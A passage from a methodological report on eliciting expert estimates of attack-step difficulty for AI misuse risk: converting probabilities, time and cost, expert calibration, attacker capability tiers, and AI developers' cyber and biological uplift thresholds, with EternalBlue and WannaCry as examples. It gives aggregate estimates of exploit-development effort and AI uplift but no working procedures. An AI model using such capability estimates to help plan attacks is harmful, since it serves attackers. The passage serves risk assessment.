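| 60% of attackers never succeed, and the rest have the constant rate in the first row | 10% | 28% | None for the whole group; 10 months for those who succeed |

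If the first two rows described different steps, the first step would be easier for an attacker with three months and the second for an attacker with a year, but judged by average time they would be equally hard. An expert who has only heard of successful attackers might answer "ten months" in the third case too.

The table also shows which way the constant-rate conversion is likely to be wrong. Using it to turn a twelve-month probability into a three-month one gives too high a figure if the step needs long preparation, and too low a figure if the capable attackers finish within weeks and nobody else ever succeeds. For periods longer than the one the panel considered, the conversion overstates the attacker's chances whenever some attackers can never complete the step.

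Some models allow for attackers who never succeed. Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström (2021), in *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages*, combine the probability that an attacker can ever complete a step with a constant rate of completion for those who can, as in the third row. They searched for published figures on 266 attack steps and 41 defences, and found usable ones for 198 steps and 12 defences.

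But converting the figures proved difficult. In one example, an attacker has a 71.2% chance of completing a step within one day. Xiong and colleagues turn this into a 71.2% chance of ever completing it, with an average time of one day for those who do. Only 63% of the attackers who ever succeed then finish within the first day, so the chance of success within one day drops to 45%. The original figure is consistent with a constant rate of success and an average time of 0.8 days, but also with a curve on which 71.2% of attackers finish within the day and the rest never do, so it isn't enough to determine which is right.

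Another step has a 35% chance of success because a source stated that the technique affects 35% of organisations. The share of organisations affected depends on how many attackers tried the technique and how often, so it could be far from the chance that one attacker succeeds.

A curve can also level off because the defender stops the attack. In Outkin and colleagues' example of an attack on a power grid, the intruder's software looks for the devices that control the equipment. Each hour, it has a 32% chance of finding them undetected, a 50% chance of being caught and an 18% chance of still searching. The chance of success before detection is 32% after one hour and 38% after two, and never rises above 39%. Applying the constant-rate formula to the first hour's 32% would give 95% after eight hours. The true chance could pass 39% only if a caught attacker could start again.

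### Converting time into cost

If the attacker spends money steadily, the cost of working on a step for time t is

C = F + st

where F is the cost of fixed purchases and s is the spending rate. Suppose a team costs $60,000 a month and needs $100,000 of equipment before it starts. Three months of work then cost $280,000 and twelve months cost $820,000. If the rate of success is constant and the average time is ten months, the team has a 26% chance of succeeding on the smaller budget and a 70% chance on the larger one. The curve has the same heights as before, with dollars in place of months.

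Converting time into cost loses no information if the analyst records the purchases and the spending rate. Without that record, nobody can work out the time from the cost. Halstead and Righetti's middle estimate of $546,000 for EternalBlue assumes three analysts working for one year, but the same sum would pay for one analyst for three years.

Converting a cost into a probability is much harder. Halstead and Righetti think an exploit like EternalBlue plausibly costs between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, mostly for skilled labour. A criminal group at the OC3 level has up to $1 million, so it can probably afford one, yet they put the chance that such a group could develop one in a year at only 6%. They estimate 33% for states at the OC4 level, which have $10 million and 100 people, partly because WannaCry suggests that North Korea could not write such an exploit itself. We therefore can't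 infer much about where the curve levels off from whether an attacker has enough money.

Having too little money seems to be stronger evidence, but it rules out hobbyists only if the cost is in cash or their time is limited too. Halstead and Righetti argue that hobbyists with $1,000 and lone professionals with $10,000 are extremely unlikely to develop an exploit like EternalBlue, partly because the cost is so far above their budgets. Their lowest figure for EternalBlue, $182,000, is one analyst's salary and overheads for a year. A lone hacker who works unpaid for a year puts in the same labour without spending that money.

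### A different curve for each level of skill

Time and cost measure the effort an attacker spends, while skill changes the curve relating that effort to the chance of success. The curve usually rises earlier and levels off higher for more skilled attackers. For each skill tier, the second wave of the worm survey gives one point on the curve, which is the chance of developing an exploit like EternalBlue with 12 months of effort. The table adds the chance at three months that a constant rate would imply.

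| Attacker | Median expert, 12 months | Implied, 3 months | Median superforecaster, 12 months | Implied, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One professional hacker | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 experienced hackers | 1% | 0.3% | 25% | 7% |
| 100 state-level hackers | 27% | 8% | 70% | 26% |
| 1,000 state-level hackers | 94% | 51% | 95% | 53% |

The implied figures could be badly wrong. The superforecasters' chance at three months would also be 25% if every capable team of ten needed only two months, but zero if every such team needed ten months.

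Asking a panel what skill the step requires would reduce this table to a single tier. If "requires" means the lowest tier with at least a 50% chance in 12 months, the median expert's answer is the team of 1,000 and the median superforecaster's is the team of 100. Nobody could tell from the answer "a team of 100" that the estimate for that tier was 70%, or that it was 25% for the tier below.

Some of these conversions are therefore much safer than others.

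| Conversion | What the analyst has to know or assume |
|---|---|
| Whole curve to probability, median time or average time | Nothing more |
| Time to cost, or cost to time | Fixed purchases and the spending rate |
| Probability at one budget to average time, or the reverse | The shape of the curve and the share of attackers who never succeed |
| Curves for every tier to the skill required | An effort budget and a minimum chance of success |
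| Skill required to probability | The height of the curve for that tier, which is what the analyst wants to find out |

Repeated attempts fit on the same curve if each attempt takes a known amount of effort.

### Asking for several points on the curve

A panel can estimate several points on the curve instead of estimating one and guessing the rest. The first question would be how many of 100 such attackers would ever complete the step. The next would be how many would complete it within three months and within 12 months. "Ever" needs a practical limit, such as five years or the date when a software company fixes the flaw.

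Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how many patients will be alive long after a trial has ended. *Extrapolating Survival from Randomized Trials Using External Data* gives the same constant-rate formula for patients. One estimate of five-year survival is enough to calculate the death rate if it is constant, but a rate that can rise or fall requires estimates at several times. The paper also suggests asking how many patients out of 100 will survive.

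In *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* (2022), Ayers, Cope and colleagues did this for a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial had followed patients for about 13 months, and six experts estimated how many would be alive after three, five and ten years. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (2019), Cope, Ayers and colleagues combined experts' estimates with trial data for a leukaemia treatment. The medical experts could start from data on the patients' first year, but a panel on attack steps usually has no such data and must estimate the whole curve.

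Suppose an expert says that 5 attackers in 100 would complete the step within three months, 25 within 12 months and 40 eventually. An analyst who had only the 12-month answer and assumed a constant rate would calculate 44% after two years and 76% after five, both above the 40% the expert expects to succeed eventually. With all three answers, the analyst can estimate the percentage at times in between fairly safely. A straight line between the three-month and 12-month answers gives about 12% at six months, and a smooth curve through the same points gives nearly the same figure.

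Experts' answers are also easier to combine when each expert gives the chance of success by a set time. Suppose one expert thinks a step takes three months on average and another thinks it takes 30, and both assume a constant rate of success. Averaging their times gives 16.5 months, which implies a 52% chance of success within a year. Averaging their rates implies 89%. If they had estimated the chance at 12 months directly, they would have said 98% and 33%, which average 66%.

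The worm survey shows why a second point is useful. Halstead and Righetti asked about capability over three months in the first wave and over 12 months in the second, to match the yearly risk they wanted to estimate. This makes the two sets of answers hard to compare. Suppose a respondent answered 10% in the first wave and 30% in the second. If the rate is constant, 10% in three months becomes 34% in 12, so the respondent would now think the attackers slightly less capable. If all capable attackers finish within three months, the respondent would now think three times as many are capable. Asking about both periods in both waves would have shown how the respondent's view had changed.

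The survey's AI scenario kept its original period of three months, in which 25% of lone professional hackers can develop the exploit working full-time. By month 12, the share would reach 68% at a constant success rate, but would still be 25% if nobody else could ever do it. Respondents asked to estimate capability over a year had to choose between these possibilities. Also giving the share after one month would have helped. If 24% had already succeeded by then, the share would have almost stopped rising by month three, whereas 5% would suggest that many more hackers were still making progress.

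Asking for three points on each curve triples the number of answers. The ten-step pathway that needed 100 questions about a single quantity would need 300, which would take each expert at least 15 days if every answer took as long as before. It would probably take less, because the expert has to read and think about each scenario only once.

A study could also ask for three points on the curve only for the steps where its shape matters most. For three likely bottleneck steps and two kinds of attacker, each with and without AI, this takes 36 questions. Asking for one probability for each of the other seven steps adds 28, for a total of 64. The budgets in those questions would still have to allow for the time and money the attacker needs for the other steps.

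## Which quantities experts estimate most reliably

A quantity that converts easily into others is of little use if experts estimate it badly. They may disagree with one another, their best guesses may be inaccurate, or they may be poorly calibrated, which means that the truth falls inside their stated ranges less often, or more often, than they claim.

Suppose three experts estimate, without doing the arithmetic, the thief's chance of opening the office cabinet within ten hours. They answer 59%, 60% and 61%, and each is 90% sure that the true figure is within five points of their answer. They agree almost perfectly, but the true figure, 36%, is outside all three ranges. A second panel answers 15%, 35% and 60%, with ranges of 5–40%, 15–60% and 30–85%. Its members disagree, but all their ranges contain the true figure and their answers average 37%. An analyst who didn't know the true figure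 would probably trust the first panel more.

Most studies of attack steps can measure only how much experts agree, because nobody knows the true answers. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts because there were no quantitative data on how difficult such attacks are, so they also had little to check the answers against.

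### Where SaferAI's experts disagreed

The nine experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated both probabilities and open-ended quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack. Their answers varied much more on the quantities. That variance grew as the assumed AI became able to solve harder test tasks, while the variance on the probabilities stayed about the same.

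SaferAI's researchers point out that both effects, which seem to favour asking for probabilities, could arise simply because a probability can't exceed 100%. In their ransomware model, the panel estimated five of the steps that make up the 6.4% chance of a successful attack, and the baselines for those steps were between 50% and 80%. Even an expert who thought AI would make all five certain would raise the overall chance only to 58.5%, about nine times the baseline. A narrow spread within that limit doesn't show that the experts know more about probabilities than about numbers of attackers.

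Answers of 1% and 10% differ tenfold, though they are only nine points apart. Halstead and Righetti found disagreement of this size in the second wave of their worm survey. Some experts gave mid-tier states (OC4) a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an exploit like EternalBlue, while others put it above 50%. Only four security experts took part in that wave.

The median security expert and the median superforecaster were furthest apart in percentage points on OC4, where they gave 27% and 70%. As a ratio, the gap was much larger on OC3, where they gave 1% and 25%. Halstead and Righetti's own estimates lie between the two medians for both tiers, but this is not independent support, because they had adjusted their estimates to fit the survey.

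### Panels of simulated experts

SaferAI also tried replacing the experts with a language model. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of security specialists and had it make the same estimates in each role. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

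Again, this measures agreement, not accuracy. The human and simulated experts saw the same baselines, and any two experts who start from a baseline of 70% and raise it modestly will give similar estimates. The simulated experts also agreed more with one another than the humans did, but they were five versions of one model.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with two other models and found a similar pattern. Both models' probability estimates followed the human medians well, but their estimates of the number of groups and attempts diverged. For the more capable AI systems, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a larger increase than the humans did, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to the baseline, so the answers on those counts weren't consistently low this time.

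Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement to an unclear question. The briefing for the ransom estimate gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment if the victim pays, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. When they stated the question explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median for every level of AI ability. At least some of the extra disagreement on quantities may therefore come from unclear definitions, which researchers can fix.

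Combining quantities in one question also seems to reduce agreement. Karlzen, Bengtsson and Hallberg, in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, cite research in which people agreed more when they rated a threat's probability and severity separately than when they rated its overall risk.

Agreement on probabilities can be poor too. In the pilot study by Murray and colleagues, two discussion groups were asked to estimate the same probability for the same five puzzles. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5.1 and the higher group.

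### Do experts know when they are unsure?

An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to give a wider range. SaferAI's researchers therefore checked whether each expert's ranges were wider on the questions where the expert was further from the group's average. The correlation between width and distance ran from 0.08 (almost none) to 0.8 (strong), with an average of 0.38 across the experts. Some experts seem to have allowed for their disagreement with the group, and others hardly at all. This check doesn't show whether the estimates were accurate, because the whole group could have been far from the truth.

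In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues surveyed 15 participants in an international cyber defence exercise. The participants estimated the chance that an attacker could run code on a defending team's machine in eight scenarios. The standard deviation of their answers was 8 to 15 percentage points in the four scenarios where the attacker already had a user's access to the targeted service, and 22 to 30 points in the other four. Part of this difference may again come from the 100% ceiling, since the average answers were 66 to 86% in the first four scenarios and 43 to 55% in the rest.

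The participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average ratings were 3.2 to 3.6 for the scenarios with access and 3.1 to 3.3 for those without, so confidence hardly fell even though disagreement more than doubled. Giving more weight to the confident answers would have helped little. Some participants said afterwards that they would have preferred to give a distribution instead of a single percentage.

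Self-assessment performed no better when researchers could check the answers. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) analyses four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants in total and tests three possible signs of participants' calibration. Neither experience nor participants' opinions of their own expertise correlated significantly with calibration, but consensus did, with an average correlation of 0.41.

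That gives some support to using agreement when nothing better is available, although a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. The correlation also shows only that participants closer to the consensus tended to be better calibrated than other participants. A panel that agrees more about probabilities than about quantities isn't necessarily better calibrated on probabilities.

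### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for cases where the organisers can't check the experts' answers. The experts also answer calibration questions, to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and equally often on either side of the median.

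The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from those percentages as the expert being scored. If an expert answers ten questions, and five true values fall between the low value and the median and five between the median and the high value, the score is about 0.55. If two true values fall below the low value, two between the low value and the median, three between the median and the high value, and three above the high value, the score is about 0.014. The method multiplies the calibration score by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives more weight to experts with a higher product.

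Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, used Cooke's method to estimate how long a professional tester would need to find a previously unknown flaw in software. They covered 16 types of project, each with a different combination of four security measures. By their estimates, two weeks are enough for a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw in every type of project, and one working week is enough for a 95% chance in some. None of the four measures made a striking difference. Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013), in *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*, asked a similar question about companies' web applications.

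The researchers tested the judgement of the experts who gave these time estimates, but they used other questions, so the test's value depends on how similar those questions were to the ones about time. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) gives the number of new types of ransomware in the past year as an example of a calibration question. Someone who reads industry reports closely could answer it well and still be a poor judge of how often an attacker gets into a network.

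### Checks on probabilities

Lorenz and Fritz had their simulated experts predict how often AI agents succeed on three sets of hacking tests, where the true success rates were public. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true rate in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the test.

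The predictions were much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests. On one of the three sets, the correlation with the true success rates fell from 0.92 to −0.40. For experts, estimating an attack step is more like predicting without the names, because nobody has a list of success rates for similar criminal groups.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong probabilities. They changed three estimates in an attack scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and told the reviewer only that the scenario might contain false values. Each time, the reviewer's comments leaned towards the original estimate. But when the researchers had raised the most likely value for one step from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called the figures only "probably a little high". With one reviewer and three estimates, this is only weak evidence that experts can tell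 whether an estimate is too high or too low without knowing by how much.

Past attacks can also be used to check estimates if the question is clear enough. Halstead and Righetti asked whether attackers who already had the exploit could build the rest of a worm within 12 months. For a state-level team of 100, the median security expert answered 55% and the median superforecaster 95%. Halstead and Righetti place North Korea at this level. It released WannaCry about a month after the exploit leaked, and they put the probability at about 100%. The experts' 55% looks far too low if the question is whether states at this level can do it, but it might be right if the question is what share of them can, because other states may be less capable than North Korea.

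Experts may overestimate small probabilities. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and underestimated deaths from common ones such as heart disease. If experts do the same with attack steps, they will understate how much AI helps attackers who rarely succeed. For example, if AI raises the true chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, but a panel estimates 1% without AI and 3% with it, the panel's estimates imply a threefold increase instead of a tenfold one.

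Frequency wording, such as "how many of 100 groups", doesn't necessarily remove this bias, since the people in that study were estimating numbers of deaths, not percentages. The best-known evidence for frequencies is *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), in which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out the chance that a patient with a positive test has a disease. People solved 46% of the problems stated in frequencies and 16% of those stated in probabilities. But the problems supplied all the necessary numbers, whereas a panel has to estimate them. Frequency wording is probably still worth using because it makes clear which groups or attempts the experts should count.

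### Checks on time and cost

Researchers have checked far more estimates of time than of attack probabilities, though most of those time estimates were for ordinary work. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. This tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take is called the planning fallacy.

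A study of the planning fallacy found that people underestimate their own completion times but not those of others. The fallacy may therefore not affect a panel on attack steps, whose members estimate how long other people will take. Adding 50% to the panel's time estimates to correct for it could make them less accurate.

Software projects are a closer comparison, because writing an exploit is also programming. According to Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), projects take on average about 30% more work than estimated. When developers are 90% sure that the true figure is inside their range, it is there only 60–70% of the time. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007), seven professionals unknowingly estimated some tasks twice, and their two answers differed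 by 71% on average.

An error of 30% is small compared with the disagreements over probabilities in the worm survey. If an expert thinks a step takes ten months on average and it really takes 13, the expert would put the chance of success within three months at 26% when it is really 21%, assuming a constant rate of success. But software developers mostly estimate work that they know how to do and expect to finish. The worm survey's respondents disagreed about whether the attackers could do the work at all, and evidence from completed projects doesn't show how well anyone judges that.

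For attack steps, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* has data on real exploits, including the labour needed to create them. A panel could estimate that labour before seeing the data. This would also test cost estimates reasonably well, since most of an exploit's cost is skilled labour.

Respondents to the worm survey estimated when AI would enable a quarter of lone professional hackers to develop an exploit like EternalBlue within three months. The median estimate was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Given the progress of AI models in 2026, Halstead and Righetti describe both dates as conservative. This suggests caution about panels' forecasts of AI progress, but estimating how many hours a given attacker would need with a given AI system is a different task.

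### Asking about things that someone could observe

Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), *Uncertain Judgements* by O'Hagan and colleagues (2006) and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2014) all advise asking experts about quantities that someone could, in principle, observe. One test is whether you can imagine an experiment that would settle the answer, even if it would be too expensive or illegal to run.

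If the organisers can describe an experiment that would measure a quantity, the experts are more likely to have the same thing in mind and can compare it with what they have seen. The organisers can also score the answers if the outcome ever becomes known. Nobody observes the constant rate λ from the conversion formula directly, so the organisers should ask when half of the groups would have succeeded and calculate λ from the answer.

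All five ways of asking about an attack step need some rewording to pass.

| Quantity | Wording that fails the test | Wording that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that this group succeeds | How many of 100 such groups would succeed within three months? |
| Time | How long the step takes | When would the 50th of 100 such groups succeed, if it does so within five years? |
| Cost | What the step costs | How much would a group have spent on wages, equipment and computing by the time it succeeds? |
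| Failed attempts | The chance per attempt | How many of 100 such groups would succeed on their first attempt, and how many within five? |
| Skill | The level the step requires | How many of 100 people with two years of unsupervised laboratory work would succeed within three months? |

No one can check an estimate that one group has a 30% chance of success, because the group either succeeds or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether 30% was right. Questions about time and cost need the least rewording to make their answers checkable, since anyone who watched a group succeed could record both. The most rewording is needed for questions about skill, because no experiment could show that a step is worth 18 points on the attack potential scale.

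Asking about an observable quantity ensures that the question has an answer, but the answer can still be very hard to estimate. For example, the number of criminal groups that use ransomware can in principle be counted, but SaferAI's experts disagreed more about such quantities than about probabilities.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have asked experts to estimate all five quantities for the same attack steps and then checked which estimates were most accurate. The evidence for each quantity comes from different people doing different tasks, judged by different standards. For example, software developers' errors in hours of work can't be ranked directly against security experts' disagreements in percentage points.

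Researchers have had good opportunities for such a test. Holm and colleagues handed out their survey before an exercise in which a team of 16 attacked the networks described in the questions. The laboratory trial with novices recorded success, time and attempts for the same five tasks. Before a trial like that, the organisers could randomly assign each expert one version of the question, so that an answer about time didn't influence an answer about probability. They could then convert every answer into the same prediction, such as how many participants would succeed by week four and by week eight, and compare the errors. An answer that needs extra assumptions to produce the prediction would be at a disadvantage, as it is in a real risk estimate.

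Some versions of the question would reveal less than others even if the experts were perfectly informed. If asked how long half the participants would need, an expert who already knew the results of the novice trial would answer "not within eight weeks" for three of the five tasks. Asking for the number of successes per 100 would have distinguished those three tasks. Five tasks are too few to rank the versions, but organisers could add many more steps fairly cheaply by having experts predict the results of AI models on cyber ranges.

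## How step estimates relate to types of attacker and risk thresholds

To find out who could complete a step, an analyst has to compare an estimate such as "five months and $400,000" with the resources of each type of attacker. To find out whether a developer should act because AI has made the step easier, the analyst then has to compare the estimate with a threshold that somebody has set.

### Placing a step in a tier

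A group that can afford a step may still be unlikely to complete it. Cost looks like the easiest quantity to relate to types of attacker, because RAND's definitions give every operational capacity level a budget, from $1,000 at OC1 to $1 billion at OC5. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an exploit like EternalBlue costs $100,000 to $1 million, which is 10 to 100 times the $10,000 budget at OC2 but within the $1 million budget at OC3. However, the median security expert in their survey gave an OC3 group only a 1% chance of developing such an exploit.

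The gap may exist because none of the group's ten professionals can find this kind of flaw. Lack of time doesn't explain it, because the survey allowed 12 months of effort and RAND allows an OC3 operation only "several months". The budget also has to cover failed projects. If a project costs $300,000 and one in five succeeds, $1 million pays for three, which gives a 49% chance of at least one success and leaves $100,000 for the rest of the attack.

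Cost can rule out a level of attacker more reliably, but only if the analyst knows whether to count wages. An NSA analyst costs about $240,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, the 100 people in an OC4 operation would cost $24 million, more than twice the level's budget. An expert who prices labour at American rates could easily place a step one level too high.

The large gaps between budgets also mean that steps with very different costs can fall into the same level. A step that costs $50,000 is too expensive for an OC2 operation but takes only a twentieth of an OC3 budget. Each of RAND's levels covers everything up to its limit, so this step counts as OC3, as do steps that cost $11,000 or $900,000. If AI cut the cost of a step from $900,000 to $50,000, its level would stay the same, but a cut from $11,000 to $9,000 would lower it.

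Rounding up to OC3 can also leave out most of the attackers who could afford the step. Suppose there are 50,000 lone professional hackers at OC2, and 2% of them could raise $50,000. An analyst who rounded up would miss all 1,000 of these people, which is as many as the highest estimate for the number of groups in OC3. It is safer to keep the estimate in dollars and ask what share of each tier could pay.

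Each level also has a time limit, from several days at OC1 to years at OC5, but each limit applies to a different number of people. A step that takes 12 person-months would occupy a lone hacker for a year, far longer than the several weeks allowed at OC2. Ten people could finish in five or six weeks if they can divide the work evenly, but they might need most of a year if one specialist has to do most of it. Time and cost can also correspond to different levels, especially with AI. A model that finds a flaw in three days with $100,000 of computing fits OC1 by time and OC3 by cost.

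To use an estimate of failed attempts, the analyst has to know how much money and time each attempt takes. If an attempt costs $2,000 and takes a week, an OC1 operation doesn't have the resources for even one, but an OC2 operation can make five. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the OC2 operation has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Analysts can compare the skill a step requires with the skills of a tier's staff. For the EternalBlue exploit, this would probably have worked better than comparing costs. An expert who said the exploit required "someone who has found serious flaws in well-defended software" would have named something most criminal groups lack. But RAND describes the general experience of staff at each tier, so the analyst still has to judge how many groups employ such a person.

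A probability estimate already refers to a stated attacker, so nobody needs to look up that attacker's budget. But someone has to choose a cut-off probability before anyone can say that a tier "can" complete the step. Based on the median security expert's answers, the exploit is an OC3 step if the cut-off is 1%, an OC4 step if it is 10% and an OC5 step if it is 50%.

The right cut-off depends partly on how many attackers are in the tier. If the percentages are the share of attackers able to do the step, a tier has one capable attacker on average when the share is 0.002% of 50,000 lone professionals, 0.2% of 500 criminal groups, about 3% of 30 mid-level states or 20% of five leading states. With a uniform cut-off of 10%, an analyst could declare a step beyond the lone professionals (OC2) when 8% of them, or 4,000 people, could do it.

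Probabilities for several tiers also allow a consistency check. Each tier includes the capabilities of the tiers below it, so the estimated probability for a given step should never fall as the tier rises. If it does, the experts probably had different targets or methods in mind. Insiders are an exception, since an employee with a key may get further than a large team of foreign hackers.

### Developers' capability thresholds

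Attacker tiers show who could complete a step. Developers' risk thresholds are supposed to show when a change in who could complete it matters, but their wording doesn't specify much of how to measure that change.

For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a similar threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's threshold covers making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, whereas OpenAI's covers only creation. Estimates for laboratory steps alone could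 therefore provide most of what is needed to test OpenAI's threshold, but not Anthropic's.

An ability share fits both thresholds well, because both are about what people with little training become able to do. Neither company says how large the increase must be. Anthropic describes adequate safeguards in terms of probability, though. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

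The baseline can matter as much as the size of the increase. Suppose 1% of novices could complete a step with the tools of 2021, 8% could with last year's AI models, and 9% can with a new one. The new model adds eight percentage points over the 2021 tools, which OpenAI uses as its baseline, and one point over the models people already have.

Anthropic's second biological threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team can use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision in May was meant to make this threshold track the threat more closely.

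This threshold is mainly about skill, but a panel could test it with probabilities. Suppose experts give the team a 30% chance of success with the specialist, 20% with the new model instead, and 5% with neither. The model then adds 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for the specialist. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough for the model to count as a substitute.

Experts need to estimate different quantities for OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks than for its biological one. A model reaches the cyber threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It could do this just by making attacks faster or cheaper, which a panel that estimated only probabilities might miss, even though it might detect a model that crossed the biological threshold.

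OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold by what a model can do, without reference to a human attacker. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. Repeated runs can measure how often a model succeeds on a given system, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

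In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Later that month, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

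The Frontier Model Forum reported in February that Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Developers call this a capability threshold, but testing it requires estimating harm. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's July policy omits cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with Californian law.

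| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Quantity that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" | Tools of 2021 | Ability share |
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with, for example, a science degree | "Significant" | Not stated | Ability share, over the whole pathway |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist | AI models of 2023 | Skill |
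| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Removes bottlenecks to scaling | Existing bottlenecks | Time and cost |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody; the model works alone | Exploits for "many" hardened systems | Nothing | Chance per attempt |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, level 1 | Not stated | Enough for severe additional harm | Harm without the uplift | Expected harm |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed definition, so developers have to use their own judgement. It describes a consensus that uplift is significant when a model meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. This description gives no way to compare a reduction in one of these with a reduction in another. The forum also notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. In RAND's terms,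 most of the frameworks cover OC1 and OC2, although the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya were states.

### Thresholds that a study could measure

A developer could remove some of this ambiguity by putting numbers in the threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, does so for cyberattacks. An AI model crosses the threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and if such attacks would cost no more than hiring experts. Evaluators can measure the success rate, time and cost, but the threshold doesn't show which attackers would gain. Even an OC1 operation can spend eight hours on an attack, so for amateurs the model would mainly make up for missing skill.

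The AI scenarios in the two GovAI reports can also serve as measurable thresholds. In Righetti's scenario, an additional 10% of science graduates succeed in a laboratory trial, and an expert panel judges attack plans satisfactory. In Halstead and Righetti's scenario, 25% of lone hackers develop an exploit like EternalBlue in three months.

Both thresholds are defined by who gets the help and how much it must achieve. The biological threshold is a difference between two groups, while the cyber threshold is a level that hackers with AI must reach. With a level, successes that would have happened anyway could be attributed to AI, but this hardly matters here because the median security expert gave lone hackers a 0% chance of success without further AI progress.

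The size of the trial limits how small an increase it can reliably detect, and so how small an increase a threshold can use. If 1% of graduates succeed without AI and 11% with it, a trial with about 90 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people in each group, even though that rise would double the number of capable graduates worldwide from 200,000 to 400,000.

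The trial with 153 novices was slightly too small to test even the ten-point threshold. The group with AI succeeded six percentage points more often at producing a harmless virus, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +17 points, so the true effect on that task could be above or below ten points.

A study of 40 hackers working for three months would cost $2.4 million at the NSA analyst's rate. If 10 of them succeeded, the confidence interval for the ability share would still be 13% to 41%, so the developer would have to decide in advance how to treat a result close to the threshold.

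Whether AI meets a risk threshold also depends on what access attackers have to the model. Halstead and Righetti think AI has not yet met their cyber threshold because, when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released its Mythos model without strong cyber safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of that ability would meet it. To measure what its safeguards achieve, a developer would have to test the model with and without them.

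### From a laboratory result to a yearly risk

If a trial finds the additional 10% of science graduates, Righetti's model combines this result with the better attack plans to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group.

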